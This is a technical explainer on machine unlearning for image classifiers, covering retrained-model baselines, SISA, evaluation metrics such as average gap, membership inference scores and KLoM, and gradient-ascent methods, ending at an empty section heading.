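# Adversarial machine unlearning and the selection of retained data, compared with retraining from scratch

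## What does unlearning aim at, and why is a retrained model the reference?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace most of the early work to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the California Consumer Privacy Act gives a similar right. People may request erasure after a company has already trained a model on their data. Those who run a model may also want to remove data themselves. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Machine Unlearning*, mention poisoned data, which an attacker has added to the training set to steer the model,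 and outdated data, such as old customer preferences in a recommendation system.

Deleting a record from a database is easy because the record sits in one place, but removing its influence from a neural network is hard. Training sets the network's weights to random numbers, then repeatedly adjusts all of them to reduce the loss (a measure of error) on a small batch of examples. Each batch leaves a slight change spread over the whole network, and every later update starts from the changed weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that no efficient function measures what one example contributed to the final weights of a deep network, so that contribution can't simply be subtracted. A company can therefore wipe a record from its disks and still run a model that has memorised it, sometimes well enough for an attacker to extract it. Differential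 privacy, a way of training that limits how far any single example can shift the model, does not solve the problem, because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn at all.

Let *D* be the training set, *F* the forget set (the examples whose influence should be removed) and *R* the retain set, which is everything in *D* outside *F*. A training algorithm *A* turns a dataset into weights. Running *A* on *D* gives the original model, θ₀, and running it from scratch on *R* alone gives the retrained model, θᵣ, which some papers call the oracle. An unlearning procedure *U* takes the original model, the forget set and often some retained data, and returns the unlearned model, θᵤ.

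The retrained model θᵣ is the reference because it was trained without *F*, so nothing in *F* can have influenced it. Its architecture, training recipe and other data are the same as those of θ₀, so the two models differ only because of *F* and chance.

### A distribution of models

Two runs of *A* on the same retain set end in different networks because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random, and when training runs in parallel, even the timing of the processors can alter the result. There is therefore no single θᵣ for θᵤ to match weight for weight. Retraining defines a probability distribution over models, written *A*(*R*), and unlearning aims to produce a θᵤ that looks like a draw from it.

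Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the two standard definitions. Unlearning is exact if, for every forget set, *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*R*). The approximate version allows some slack, in a form that resembles differential privacy. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set and every set *O* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*R*) ∈ *O*] + δ,

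and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The set *O* can stand for any property that somebody might test, say "gives this photograph the label *cat* with more than 99% confidence". Suppose 20% of retrained models have that property. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models may have it. Setting both numbers to zero brings back the exact definition.

For models with a convex loss (one where every local minimum is also a global minimum), some fast procedures provably meet such a bound. For large neural networks there is mostly no such proof, at least not without altering the training or losing accuracy. "Approximate unlearning" has therefore come to mean, more loosely, any change to θ₀ that takes less computation than retraining and makes the model resemble a retrained one, with the resemblance tested by experiment rather than proved.

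Both definitions are about the procedure, and inspecting a single finished model's weights can't show whether it meets them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper, explains why. Different batches can produce almost the same average gradient (the direction of the update), so two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, up to rounding. If *D* and *R* are such a pair, a company could leave the original model untouched and truthfully say that training on *R* might have produced it.

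Randomness also affects how researchers should run a comparison. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) separates the variation due to the unlearning step from the variation due to the original training run (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices). Repeating only the unlearning step on one original model leaves out the variation from training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares each unlearned model with a population of retrained models, since a single retrained model is only one possible result of retraining.

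### Forgetting does not mean getting it wrong

For most forget sets, a model retrained without the forgotten examples does not fail on them. Unlearning therefore should not aim for failure on those examples, although that is a common picture of forgetting.

In random forgetting, the forget set is a random sample of the training data. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports results for ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Models retrained without a random 10% of the training images correctly classified 100% of the retained images, 94.49% of the forgotten images and 94.33% of the test images, which no model had trained on. The last two scores are close because a retrained model hasn't trained on the forgotten images either. It recognises a forgotten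 frog because it has trained on thousands of other frogs. When the forget set was half of the training data, accuracy fell to 92.09% on forgotten images and 91.85% on test images, because the models had less data to learn from.

This agreement holds for random forget sets in general. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that for a random forget set of size |*F*|, the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on *F* differs from its test accuracy by *t* or more is at most 2·exp(−2|*F*|*t*²). For a forget set of 5,000 images, which is 10% of CIFAR-10's training set, the probability of a difference of two percentage points or more is at most about 3.7%, and for three points or more it is at most 0.025%. An unlearned model that gets, say, 60% of a random forget set right is almost certainly not behaving like a retrained one, even if it seems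 to have forgotten the set thoroughly.

What should disappear is only the extra that came from training on *F*. For a single example *x* with label *y*, a quantity that Feldman defined in 2020, the memorisation score, captures that extra:

mem(*x*) = Pr[a model trained on *D* answers *y*] − Pr[a model trained on *D* without *x* answers *y*],

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A model will call it a chair only if that very example was in its training set, so the score is high, and a model that has unlearned the example should indeed stop giving the label. An ordinary picture of a cat, correctly labelled, scores near zero. There the right outcome of unlearning is that the answer stays as it was.

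If accuracy on ordinary examples barely changes, the effect of having trained on them usually shows up in confidence. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones. A membership inference attack uses this difference to predict from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version applies a threshold to the model's confidence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran a more elaborate attack on their retrained models and scored it by how often it ranks a training image above an unseen one, so 50% is chance. The attack scored 64.17% on retained versus test images and 50.00% on forgotten versus test images. The second score is what one would hope for, since the retrained models had trained on neither the forgotten nor the test images.

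An unlearning method should make the forgotten examples indistinguishable from new ones. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) distinguish this from making the model worse on those examples. Methods that raise the loss on *F* should stop when it reaches the value it would have under retraining, but nobody knows that value without retraining.

In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training example of one class, and the correct accuracy on that class is zero, which would be a failure after random forgetting. A retrained model sees no training examples with the missing label, so it doesn't learn to predict that label. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral dissertation (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), the original ResNet-18 models score 94.42% on the CIFAR-10 class to be forgotten. The retrained models score 0% on that class and 94.83%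 on the remaining ones.

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's 0% accuracy on a forgotten class and still give quite different answers. A ResNet-18 retrained without automobiles tends to classify them as trucks, the most similar remaining class. An unlearning method could also reach 0% by assigning automobiles to the other nine classes at random. How much of this difference a comparison detects depends on which outputs it uses. The most common scores use little of this information, since they average a few gaps in accuracy and attack success.

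Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for two aims that the field has conflated. "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular examples in *F*. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept that those examples illustrate, and its reference is a model retrained without any example of that concept. The two are the same if *F* already contains every such example, as in class-wise forgetting. They differ when *F* is a few dangerous texts meant to represent a larger body of dangerous knowledge, because the retain set must then also exclude other documents containing that knowledge, which nobody may be able to list. By these definitions, privacy requests and random forgetting are untraining, although almost everybody calls them unlearning.

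### When retraining has no single answer

All of this assumes that *A* is a fixed procedure that can be rerun on *R*. Many current models are trained in several stages, each with its own data and purpose, so the order of the stages matters too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set. Two linear models are trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then given the same unlearning steps, each of which raises the loss on *F*. Their predictions diverge exponentially in the number of steps, so after enough steps they cannot both be close to the same retrained model. In the paper's experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the order of fine-tuning stages also changed how the models behaved during unlearning.

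Each order could have its own reference, namely a model retrained in that order without *F*. This seems right as a definition, but it does not help somebody who has the finished weights and no record of how they were trained, which is the situation Yu and colleagues consider. Their theorem also covers only methods that don't use retained data, so it does not prove that the goal is out of reach.

Another objection is that nobody will ever retrain the largest models. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) accepts this but still defends the retrained model as the reference. It argues that researchers without a retrained model should justify a substitute or say that they have a different goal, such as a model that no longer reveals certain content. Redefining unlearning as whatever they can measure would hide which guarantee they are offering. This position is sensible,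 and the problem hardly arises for image classifiers of moderate size, because researchers can retrain them and check.

### Exact unlearning and its price

The simplest exact method is to retrain on *R* every time a request comes in. It needs no further proof, but for a large model with frequent requests it takes far too much computation to be practical. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that requires less computation, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It arranges the training in advance so that each example can affect only a small part of the system.

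1. Split the training data into shards that share no examples, and train a separate model on each, with no exchange between them.
2. Within a shard, split the data again into slices. Train on the first slice, save the weights, add the second slice, train on, save again, and so forth.
3. To classify a new input, let all the models vote.
4. When a deletion request arrives, find the shard and slice that hold the example. Go back to the weights saved just before that slice came in, and repeat the training from there without the example.

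The other models were never trained on the deleted example, so they can stay as they are. With 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting an example from the first slice of its shard means retraining one model out of 20, which reduces retraining by a factor of 20. If the example is in the last slice, only the final stage needs repeating and the factor rises to 510, the best case for a single request.

Requests usually land in different shards, and the model for each affected shard must be retrained. With that same split, Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with less than two percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right label among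 the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each model had so little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

Removing a whole class is awkward because, if the examples are spread evenly, every shard contains some of the class and every model needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of the scheme for this case. SISA also takes extra storage for the saved weights. A more serious limitation is that developers have to choose it before training begins, so it can't be used on a single large network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

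Approximate methods usually start from the trained network θ₀ and adjust it, typically with a short period of further training. This takes a fraction of the computation that retraining needs, but it doesn't guarantee, as retraining does, that the removed data has no influence on the model.

### What "adversarial" means

The word "adversarial" is used throughout this literature with largely unrelated meanings. The most familiar is that of an adversarial example, an input *x* + *d* where the change *d* is so small that a person would hardly notice it, yet the model gives the wrong label. Attack algorithms find *d* by searching within a small radius around *x*. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use such examples as training data for unlearning.

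In other methods, the adversary is a membership inference attack that audits the unlearning by attempting to identify the forgotten examples. Training becomes a game between this attack and the unlearning procedure, which is meant to make the attack fail. The inputs may remain unchanged.

The change can also be made to the weights. The method finds the small shift in the weights that does the most harm, as measured by its chosen loss, and then updates the model to account for that shift. Finally, the choice of data can be adversarial, when someone deliberately picks the examples to forget or retain that make unlearning hardest. This doesn't involve altering any images, and it doesn't require an attacker.

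## How is the distance from a retrained model measured?

Whichever kind of adversary a method uses, its inventors usually sum up the result in one number, which tells how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one. For image classifiers the most common choice is the average gap. It needs four measurements on the unlearned model θᵤ and the same four on the retrained model θᵣ: accuracy on the forget set (FA), on the retain set (RA) and on the test set (TA), and a membership score (M), which tells how a membership inference attack fares on the forget set. The average gap is the mean of the four absolute differences:

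average gap = ¼ · ( |FAᵤ − FAᵣ| + |RAᵤ − RAᵣ| + |TAᵤ − TAᵣ| + |Mᵤ − Mᵣ| ).

All four measurements are percentages, so the gap is in percentage points, and zero means that the two models agree on all of them.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report the figures for gradient ascent, which updates the model to raise its loss on the forget set. The task is to make a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10.

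| | Gradient ascent | Retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 98.94 | 94.49 | 4.45 |
| Retain accuracy | 99.22 | 100.00 | 0.78 |
| Test accuracy | 93.39 | 94.33 | 0.94 |
| Membership score | 60.96 | 50.00 | 10.96 |

The four differences add up to 17.13, so the average gap is 4.28. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the membership score. After gradient ascent, the model also classifies too many of the forgotten images correctly, which means it has forgotten too little. The average gap doesn't show the direction of this error, because it would be the same if forget accuracy were 4.45 points below the retrained model's instead of above it.

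An average gap such as 4.28 means little without the gap of the original model, which has unlearned nothing, for comparison. In a similar experiment, Mirlach and colleagues measured a gap of 3.88 for the original model, close to 4.28, so a gap of 3 there would be hardly better than doing nothing. For a Swin-T (an image model of the transformer type, with about 28 million parameters) on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the original model's gap was 19.58 and the best method reached 3.05.

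Tables list the retrained model's gap as 0.00 because they compare it with itself, but separately retrained models also differ from each other. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report standard deviations among their retrained models of 0.20 points for forget accuracy, 0.18 for test accuracy and 0.42 for the membership score. If the variation is roughly normal, the average gap between two such models would typically be about 0.2. Differences between methods that are smaller than this are probably not meaningful.

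### A rival score without membership

Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, use a different total, which adds up the three accuracy differences and leaves membership out:

summed accuracy gap = |FAᵤ − FAᵣ| + |RAᵤ − RAᵣ| + |TAᵤ − TAᵣ|.

They report a membership score in a separate column. For the gradient-ascent model above, the average gap is 4.28 and the summed accuracy gap would be 6.17. For AMUN, the method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues that trains on adversarial examples, the average gap in the same experiment is 0.62 and the summed accuracy gap would be 2.27. The sum is 1.4 times the average for the gradient-ascent model and almost four times the average for AMUN, so no fixed factor converts one measure to the other. When two papers use different measures, a reader who sees 0.62 in one and 0.67 in the other can't tell which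 method did better.

Leaving out the membership score can also change how the methods rank. On random forgetting with Tiny-ImageNet, Cai and colleagues report three accuracy gaps that sum to 3.74 for their own method, ROSU, and 4.27 for ℓ₁-sparse, which fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The two methods' membership scores differ from the retrained model's by 17.19 and 9.96 points, respectively. Averaging all four differences gives 5.23 for ROSU and 3.56 for ℓ₁-sparse, which puts ℓ₁-sparse ahead. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ROSU ranks first with or without the membership score.

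The order of averaging and subtracting also matters. Cai and colleagues average each accuracy over their runs before subtracting, so a run that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Influence unlearning, a method that makes a single calculated change to the weights, had a mean forget accuracy of 95.67% on CIFAR-10, against 95.11% for retraining. The measured difference is therefore 0.56 points, although the standard deviation over the method's three runs was 5.51 points.

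Even average gaps computed with the same formula may not be comparable. AMUN's gap on 10% random forgetting of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 is 0.62 in its inventors' experiments and 1.46 in those of Mirlach and colleagues, who set some training images aside for other purposes and tuned the method themselves. They also compute a two-part average from test accuracy and membership, which they regard as the main signs of usefulness and forgetting. When the forget set was 1% of CIFAR-10, their own method, ReGUn, had the smallest four-part gap, at 1.21, but its two-part gap was 1.99, compared with 1.11 for an older method, Bad Teacher.

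### Membership scores

The membership score can come from several attacks, and the choice of attack affects the gap. The attacks in most earlier unlearning papers go back to work by Yeom and colleagues in 2018 and Song and colleagues in 2019, and they look at the model's confidence or loss. Cai and colleagues use one of this kind. A simple classifier, a support-vector machine, receives the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes for an image and labels the image "member" or "non-member" of the training data. To fit such a classifier, one normally gives it retained images as known members and test images as known non-members. It then labels every image in the forget set, and the score is the share that it labels non-members:

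membership score = (number of forgotten images labelled non-members) / |*F*|.

The goal is to match the retrained models' score on this measure, so a higher score isn't always better, although papers often call it the attack's "efficacy" and mark it with an upward arrow. Retrained models score 100% in class-wise forgetting. In random forgetting, the retrained models of Cai and colleagues scored 11.61% on CIFAR-10, 47.39% on CIFAR-100 and 64.50% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack mistook 88% of the forgotten images for training images, though the retrained models had never trained on them. This is probably because a model with 94% test accuracy is also very confident about most images it hasn't seen, so its confidence barely distinguishes them from training images.

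An unlearned model should therefore score near 11.61% on this task, and a higher score is not better. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, scored 40.24%, but its test accuracy had dropped to 77.22%. The attack found fewer members because the model had become worse overall.

The more elaborate attack that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran is RMIA (robust membership inference attack), which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri published in 2024. The idea is to ask whether the model is more confident about an image than models that never trained on it. Mirlach and colleagues use a version that works as follows. They train four reference models on the retain set alone. For an image *x* with label *y*, they take the probability that the unlearned model gives to *y*, divide it by the average probability that the four reference models give to *y*, and take the logarithm:

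*s*(*x*) = ln [ *p*ᵤ(*y* | *x*) / mean of *p*ᵣ(*y* | *x*) over the reference models ].

Suppose the unlearned model gives the correct label of an easy frog picture a probability of 0.99, and the reference models give it 0.97 on average. The score is 0.02, which is no evidence that the model trained on the picture, since any model would be confident about it. For a blurred picture, the unlearned model gives 0.95 and the reference models 0.30. The score is 1.15, a strong hint that the model trained on that picture. An attack that uses only confidence would rank the frog picture as more likely to be a training image.

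The area under the curve (AUC) measures the attack's success. The curve plots the share of forgotten images the attack correctly flags against the share of unseen images it wrongly flags, at every threshold on *s*. The AUC equals the share of pairs in which the attack ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one, and guessing would score 50%. The 60.96% for gradient ascent means the attack ranks the forgotten image first in about 61 of 100 such pairs.

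An AUC well below 50% is also a failure. It means the attack tends to rank forgotten images as less likely to be training data than images the model was never trained on, and an attacker who notices this can reverse the ranking. In tests by Mirlach and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet with a 1% forget set, Bad Teacher lowered the AUC to 24.98%. The reversed attack would rank the forgotten image first in about 75 of 100 pairs. Bad Teacher's AUC is the lowest in the table, but it is among the results furthest from the retrained model's 49.79%. The model before unlearning was further still, at 87.77%.

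A model that forgets too much can have as large an average gap from the retrained model as one that forgets nothing. When the forget set was 1% of CIFAR-10, the average gap was 3.88 for the original model, which had forgotten nothing, and 3.94 for AMUN, which had forgotten too much. The original model had an AUC of 60.11%, and AMUN had one of 44.17%. AMUN also classified only 87.85% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 94.22% for the retrained model.

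Agreement on the membership score alone isn't enough either. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues let the methods use only the forget set, gradient ascent produced a model with an almost perfect AUC of 49.78%. But that model classified only 4.77% of the forgotten images and 5.09% of the test images correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. It treated forgotten and test images alike because it failed on both. The accuracy terms reflect this failure and raise the average gap to 68.53.

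Changing the attack changes the gap even if the models stay the same. Mirlach and colleagues repeat their evaluation with a simple loss-based attack. For AMUN on 10% of CIFAR-10, the AUC falls from 52.63% to 49.75% and the average gap from 1.46 to 0.75. An AUC and a share of non-members are also on different scales, so a one-point difference in one isn't equivalent to a one-point difference in the other when they are averaged. Each membership score reflects only one attack, and the methods may rank differently under a stronger one.

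### KLoM: comparing distributions example by example

All of these scores average over the forget set, so errors on single images can cancel out. For example, retrained models might classify one forgotten image correctly 95% of the time and another only 5% of the time, perhaps because the second is mislabelled, while unlearned models do the reverse. Forget accuracy is then 50% for both and the difference is zero, although the unlearned models differ from the retrained ones by 90 percentage points on each image.

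Georgiev and colleagues designed KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, to detect such errors. The margin is a number that is high if a model strongly prefers the correct label to all the others, and low or negative if it doesn't. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The calculation goes like this:

1. Train 100 models from scratch on the retain set.
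2. Train another 100 models on all the data, then apply the unlearning method to each of them.
3. For one example *x*, compute the margin under every model, which gives 100 retrained and 100 unlearned margins.
4. Limit the margins to the range from −100 to 100, since some methods produce enormous values, and sort each group into the same 20 bins.
5. Compare the two histograms. With *P*ᵣ(*b*) for the share of retrained models in bin *b* and *P*ᵤ(*b*) for the share of unlearned ones,

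KLoM(*x*) = Σ_b *P*ᵣ(*b*) · ln [ *P*ᵣ(*b*) / *P*ᵤ(*b*) ].

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every example of interest in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of unseen images.

If half of the retrained models fall into one bin and half into the next, while the unlearned models split 90 to 10 between the same two bins, KLoM is 0.51. If the two groups shared no bin, the formula would divide by zero, so Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to roughly 12.

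Each example has its own score, and Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile within each of the three sets. A value of 2 on the forget set would mean that 95% of the forgotten examples score 2 or less and the other 5% are worse. This is sensible for privacy, because a good average doesn't help a person whose photograph is among the worst 5%. The retain and validation scores show whether unlearning has disturbed examples that nobody asked to remove. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use the same percentile to test gradient ascent, which mostly either left the model close to its original state or broke it.

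KLoM also detects changes in confidence that don't change any label. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers at random would pass even U-LiRA, a demanding membership test, because it treats forgotten and unseen images identically. Its KLoM would be high, however, because its margins would be very different from those of retrained models.

The margin compares the correct label with all the others combined, so it is the same whether a model trained without automobiles classifies them as trucks or spreads its probability over all the other classes, provided that its confidence in "automobile" is the same. Comparing the probabilities of all the classes would show the difference. A low KLoM also doesn't prove (ε, δ)-unlearning, because KLoM compares one output at a time, and only for the forget sets that have been tested. The measure is also noisy. A single retrained model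 in a bin with no unlearned ones adds about 0.07, so even two groups of 100 retrained models would rarely score exactly zero.

KLoM's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. The first forget set takes 200 full training runs and 100 unlearning runs. Researchers can reuse the 100 original models, but each further forget set needs 100 new retrained models, and each unlearning method or setting needs 100 more unlearning runs. Georgiev and colleagues use ResNet-9, a small network, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses only 10 models and 10 bins for a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, but still required 10 original models, 30 retrained ones for each forget set and 120 unlearned ones. With ten models, one unusual training run moves a tenth of the histogram. The maximum score also depends on the number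 of bins and the share given to empty ones, so KLoM values from different set-ups aren't comparable.

### Running time

Approximate unlearning is useful only if it takes less computation than retraining, so running time should be measured too. Cai and colleagues report that retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 33.8 minutes, while random forgetting with ROSU took 2.92 minutes, which is 11.6 times faster. Fine-tuning on the retain set took 1.64 minutes. These times depend partly on the number of passes the researchers chose, which was five for ROSU and ten for fine-tuning. Mirlach and colleagues make most of the times easier to compare by giving iterative methods the same number of passes, based on the size of the forget set, except for plain gradient ascent, which gets only two.

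Minutes also depend on the hardware, so it is more informative to report computation as a share of what full retraining uses. Georgiev and colleagues plot KLoM against this share and include models retrained for only part of the usual time. These models are a useful baseline because a method that uses 30% of the computation should at least have a lower KLoM than a retraining run stopped at 30%.

Published times usually cover one run with settings that already work, and leave out the search for those settings. For ROSU, Cai and colleagues search over the size of the weight perturbation, the learning rate and the length of the forgetting step, each across a more than thousandfold range, and report the best configuration for each task. Twelve trials at 2.92 minutes each would take longer than retraining once. The search needs to be done only once if good settings carry over from one forget set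 to the next, but otherwise it cancels most of the time saved.

How researchers pick the best run also matters. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues object to picking it after seeing the final score. They warn that with a small forget set and enough combinations of settings, even plain gradient ascent will produce a run that seems to have unlearned. Someone with a real deletion request couldn't pick a run this way, because computing the score requires retrained models. Mirlach and colleagues reserve 10% of the training images for selecting the settings. They leave these validation checks out of their running times to measure the unlearning alone.

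Comparisons also leave out the computation done before the first deletion request, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as standard practice in the field. Their own method, datamodel matching, predicts what a retrained model would output and fine-tunes the original model towards those predictions. Learning to predict requires training many models on random parts of the data, between 1,000 and 40,000 in the experiments that varied this number. They exclude this computation from their main comparison because it is done once and serves many requests. That is reasonable for a service with a constant stream of deletions, but after 10,000 preparatory training runs, it would take roughly 10,000 requests before the method used less computation than retraining each time. A faster way of making the predictions needs a thousandth of the computation but gives somewhat worse unlearning.

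The running times also exclude training the retrained models needed for evaluation: at least one for the average gap, four for the RMIA score of Mirlach and colleagues, and 100 for KLoM. For large language models, even one is usually too expensive, so researchers use other scores. Excluding evaluation is fair, because a company handling a deletion request would not retrain the model just to check the result. But without a retrained model, the company can't measure the gap for its own forget set and has to assume that a method that came close to retraining on CIFAR-10 will also do so on its data.

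## What happens when a model is trained to fail on the forget set?

Training lowers the loss on the forget set, so an obvious way to undo it is to raise that loss again. This only requires reversing the sign of the training gradient. Methods built on this idea differ in what they do to protect the retained data.

### The update rules

Let *L*(θ; *F*) be the average loss on the forget set and *L*(θ; *R*) the average loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent repeats the step

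θ ← θ + η ∇*L*(θ; *F*),

where η is the learning rate. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace it to NegGrad, a method that Golatkar and colleagues published in 2020.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, makes this rule hard to control. The loss on an example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point. Ascent also starts slowly and then speeds up, because the gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct label has size 1 − *p*. That size grows fiftyfold, from 0.01 for a memorised image with *p* = 0.99 to 0.5 once *p* has dropped to 0.5.

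Descent-ascent adds the retained data:

θ ← θ − η [∇*L*(θ; *R*) − ρ ∇*L*(θ; *F*)],

where ρ sets the strength of the ascent. Most implementations alternate between the two parts. NegGrad+, a common version, always finishes with steps on the retain set to repair the damage.

There is a good reason to expect the forget gradient to help. If the original model θ₀ is at a minimum of its training loss, the average gradient over all the data is zero, so the two parts of the data must cancel:

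|*R*| ∇*L*(θ₀; *R*) = −|*F*| ∇*L*(θ₀; *F*).

At θ₀, ascending the forget loss therefore moves the model in the same direction as descending the retain loss, which retraining minimizes. But the equation holds only at θ₀, and the two directions can differ after the first step. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem. At the retrained model, the retain gradient is zero but the forget gradient generally isn't, so descent-ascent would move past the retrained model even if it reached it.

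Random relabelling gives each forgotten example a random wrong label, then trains on these examples and the retained data in the ordinary way. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes this version, which Graves and colleagues proposed in 2021. It avoids the unlimited loss because the loss on the new labels can't fall below zero, so training can converge. But when the forgotten examples are chosen at random, the result doesn't match retraining. A model that fully learned the new labels would get none of the forgotten images right, while retrained models get about 94% of them right on CIFAR-10. A later method, SalUn, combines relabelling with a mask that limits the update to the most relevant weights (*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, 2025).

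SCRUB is an older method, from 2023, that many papers still use as a baseline. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, treat the original model as a fixed "teacher" and train a "student" that starts as an exact copy. Let *d*(*x*) be the KL divergence between the class probabilities that teacher and student give for an input *x*, and ℓ(*x*, *y*) the student's ordinary loss. The student minimises

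(α/|*R*|) Σ_R *d*(*x*) + (γ/|*R*|) Σ_R ℓ(*x*, *y*) − (1/|*F*|) Σ_F *d*(*x*),

where α and γ are weights that the user chooses. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained examples, the second keeps it accurate on them, and the third drives it away from the teacher on forgotten ones. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the third term alone and found that it also damaged performance on the retain set. Optimising everything at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, then adds a few more retain passes.

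SCRUB aims for a high error on the forget set. That suits some purposes, such as removing a bias the model learned from the forgotten labels, but for privacy the error should only be as high as it would be after retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues add a "rewind" step to address this. They save the student after every pass, and at the end they measure its error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. If that error is 8%, they go back to the saved student whose error on the forget set was closest to 8%. The held-out error is a sensible estimate of a retrained model's error on the forget set, because neither the student nor a retrained model learned from the held-out examples. But it is a single average, and it comes from a student that the unlearning may already have damaged.

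### Most runs do nothing or break the model

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent, descent-ascent and SCRUB on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They scored the results with KLoM, which compares the prediction margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Three of their nine forget sets were random samples of 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six, of the same sizes, contained images with an unusually strong common influence on the model. To find these images, the researchers started with a matrix that estimates how much each training image affects the predictions on every other image. They computed the matrix's principal components (its main patterns of variation) and took the images that best matched the first or second component.

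The experiments covered 35 combinations of learning rate and number of passes for gradient ascent, and 48 combinations for each of the other two methods. The results include every combination, not just the best. Most runs of gradient ascent and descent-ascent either stayed close to the original model or ruined it, and larger or more influential forget sets made success less likely. For influential images from the first component, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For random samples, some gradient-ascent runs came closer to the retrained model's behavior on the forget set but did serious damage on other data. The SCRUB runs all stayed near the original model. This may be partly because the student starts as a copy of the teacher. At that point *d* is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the forgetting term has no effect until something else changes the student.

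The clearest successes came from descent-ascent on a forget set from the second component. Some runs improved the forget score without breaking the model, but they took about 25% as much computation as full retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

The basic difficulty is knowing when to stop training, since the right loss on the forget set can't be determined without a retrained model. Even with a retrained model, no single stopping point is right for the whole forget set, because some examples reach their target loss sooner than others.

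This is also why picking the best run afterwards makes the method look more successful than it is. When the forget set was only ten random images, a few gradient-ascent runs had good KLoM scores on both the forgotten and the unseen images, but there was no way to identify those runs without the scores. A fair test would choose the learning rate and stopping rule beforehand, perhaps using other forget sets, and then report the results, good or bad.

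An easy dataset can also make an unlearning method look better than it is. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains many near-duplicate images. With 10% of the training data as the forget set, the original models, before any unlearning, had a KLoM of 1.79 on the forget set and 1.71 on unseen images, so a method that does almost nothing will look fine on MNIST.

Making the model fail is the wrong aim for large random forget sets, because a retrained model is about as accurate on them as on the test set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that the probability of the two accuracies differing by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2|*F*|ε²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean. The bound is weak for small sets. With 500 examples and ε = 0.02, it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing, although for a difference of ten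 percentage points it is below 0.0001. The bound is also compatible with using gradient ascent, if the ascent stops when accuracy on the forget set matches accuracy on the test set.

### A case where every step goes the wrong way

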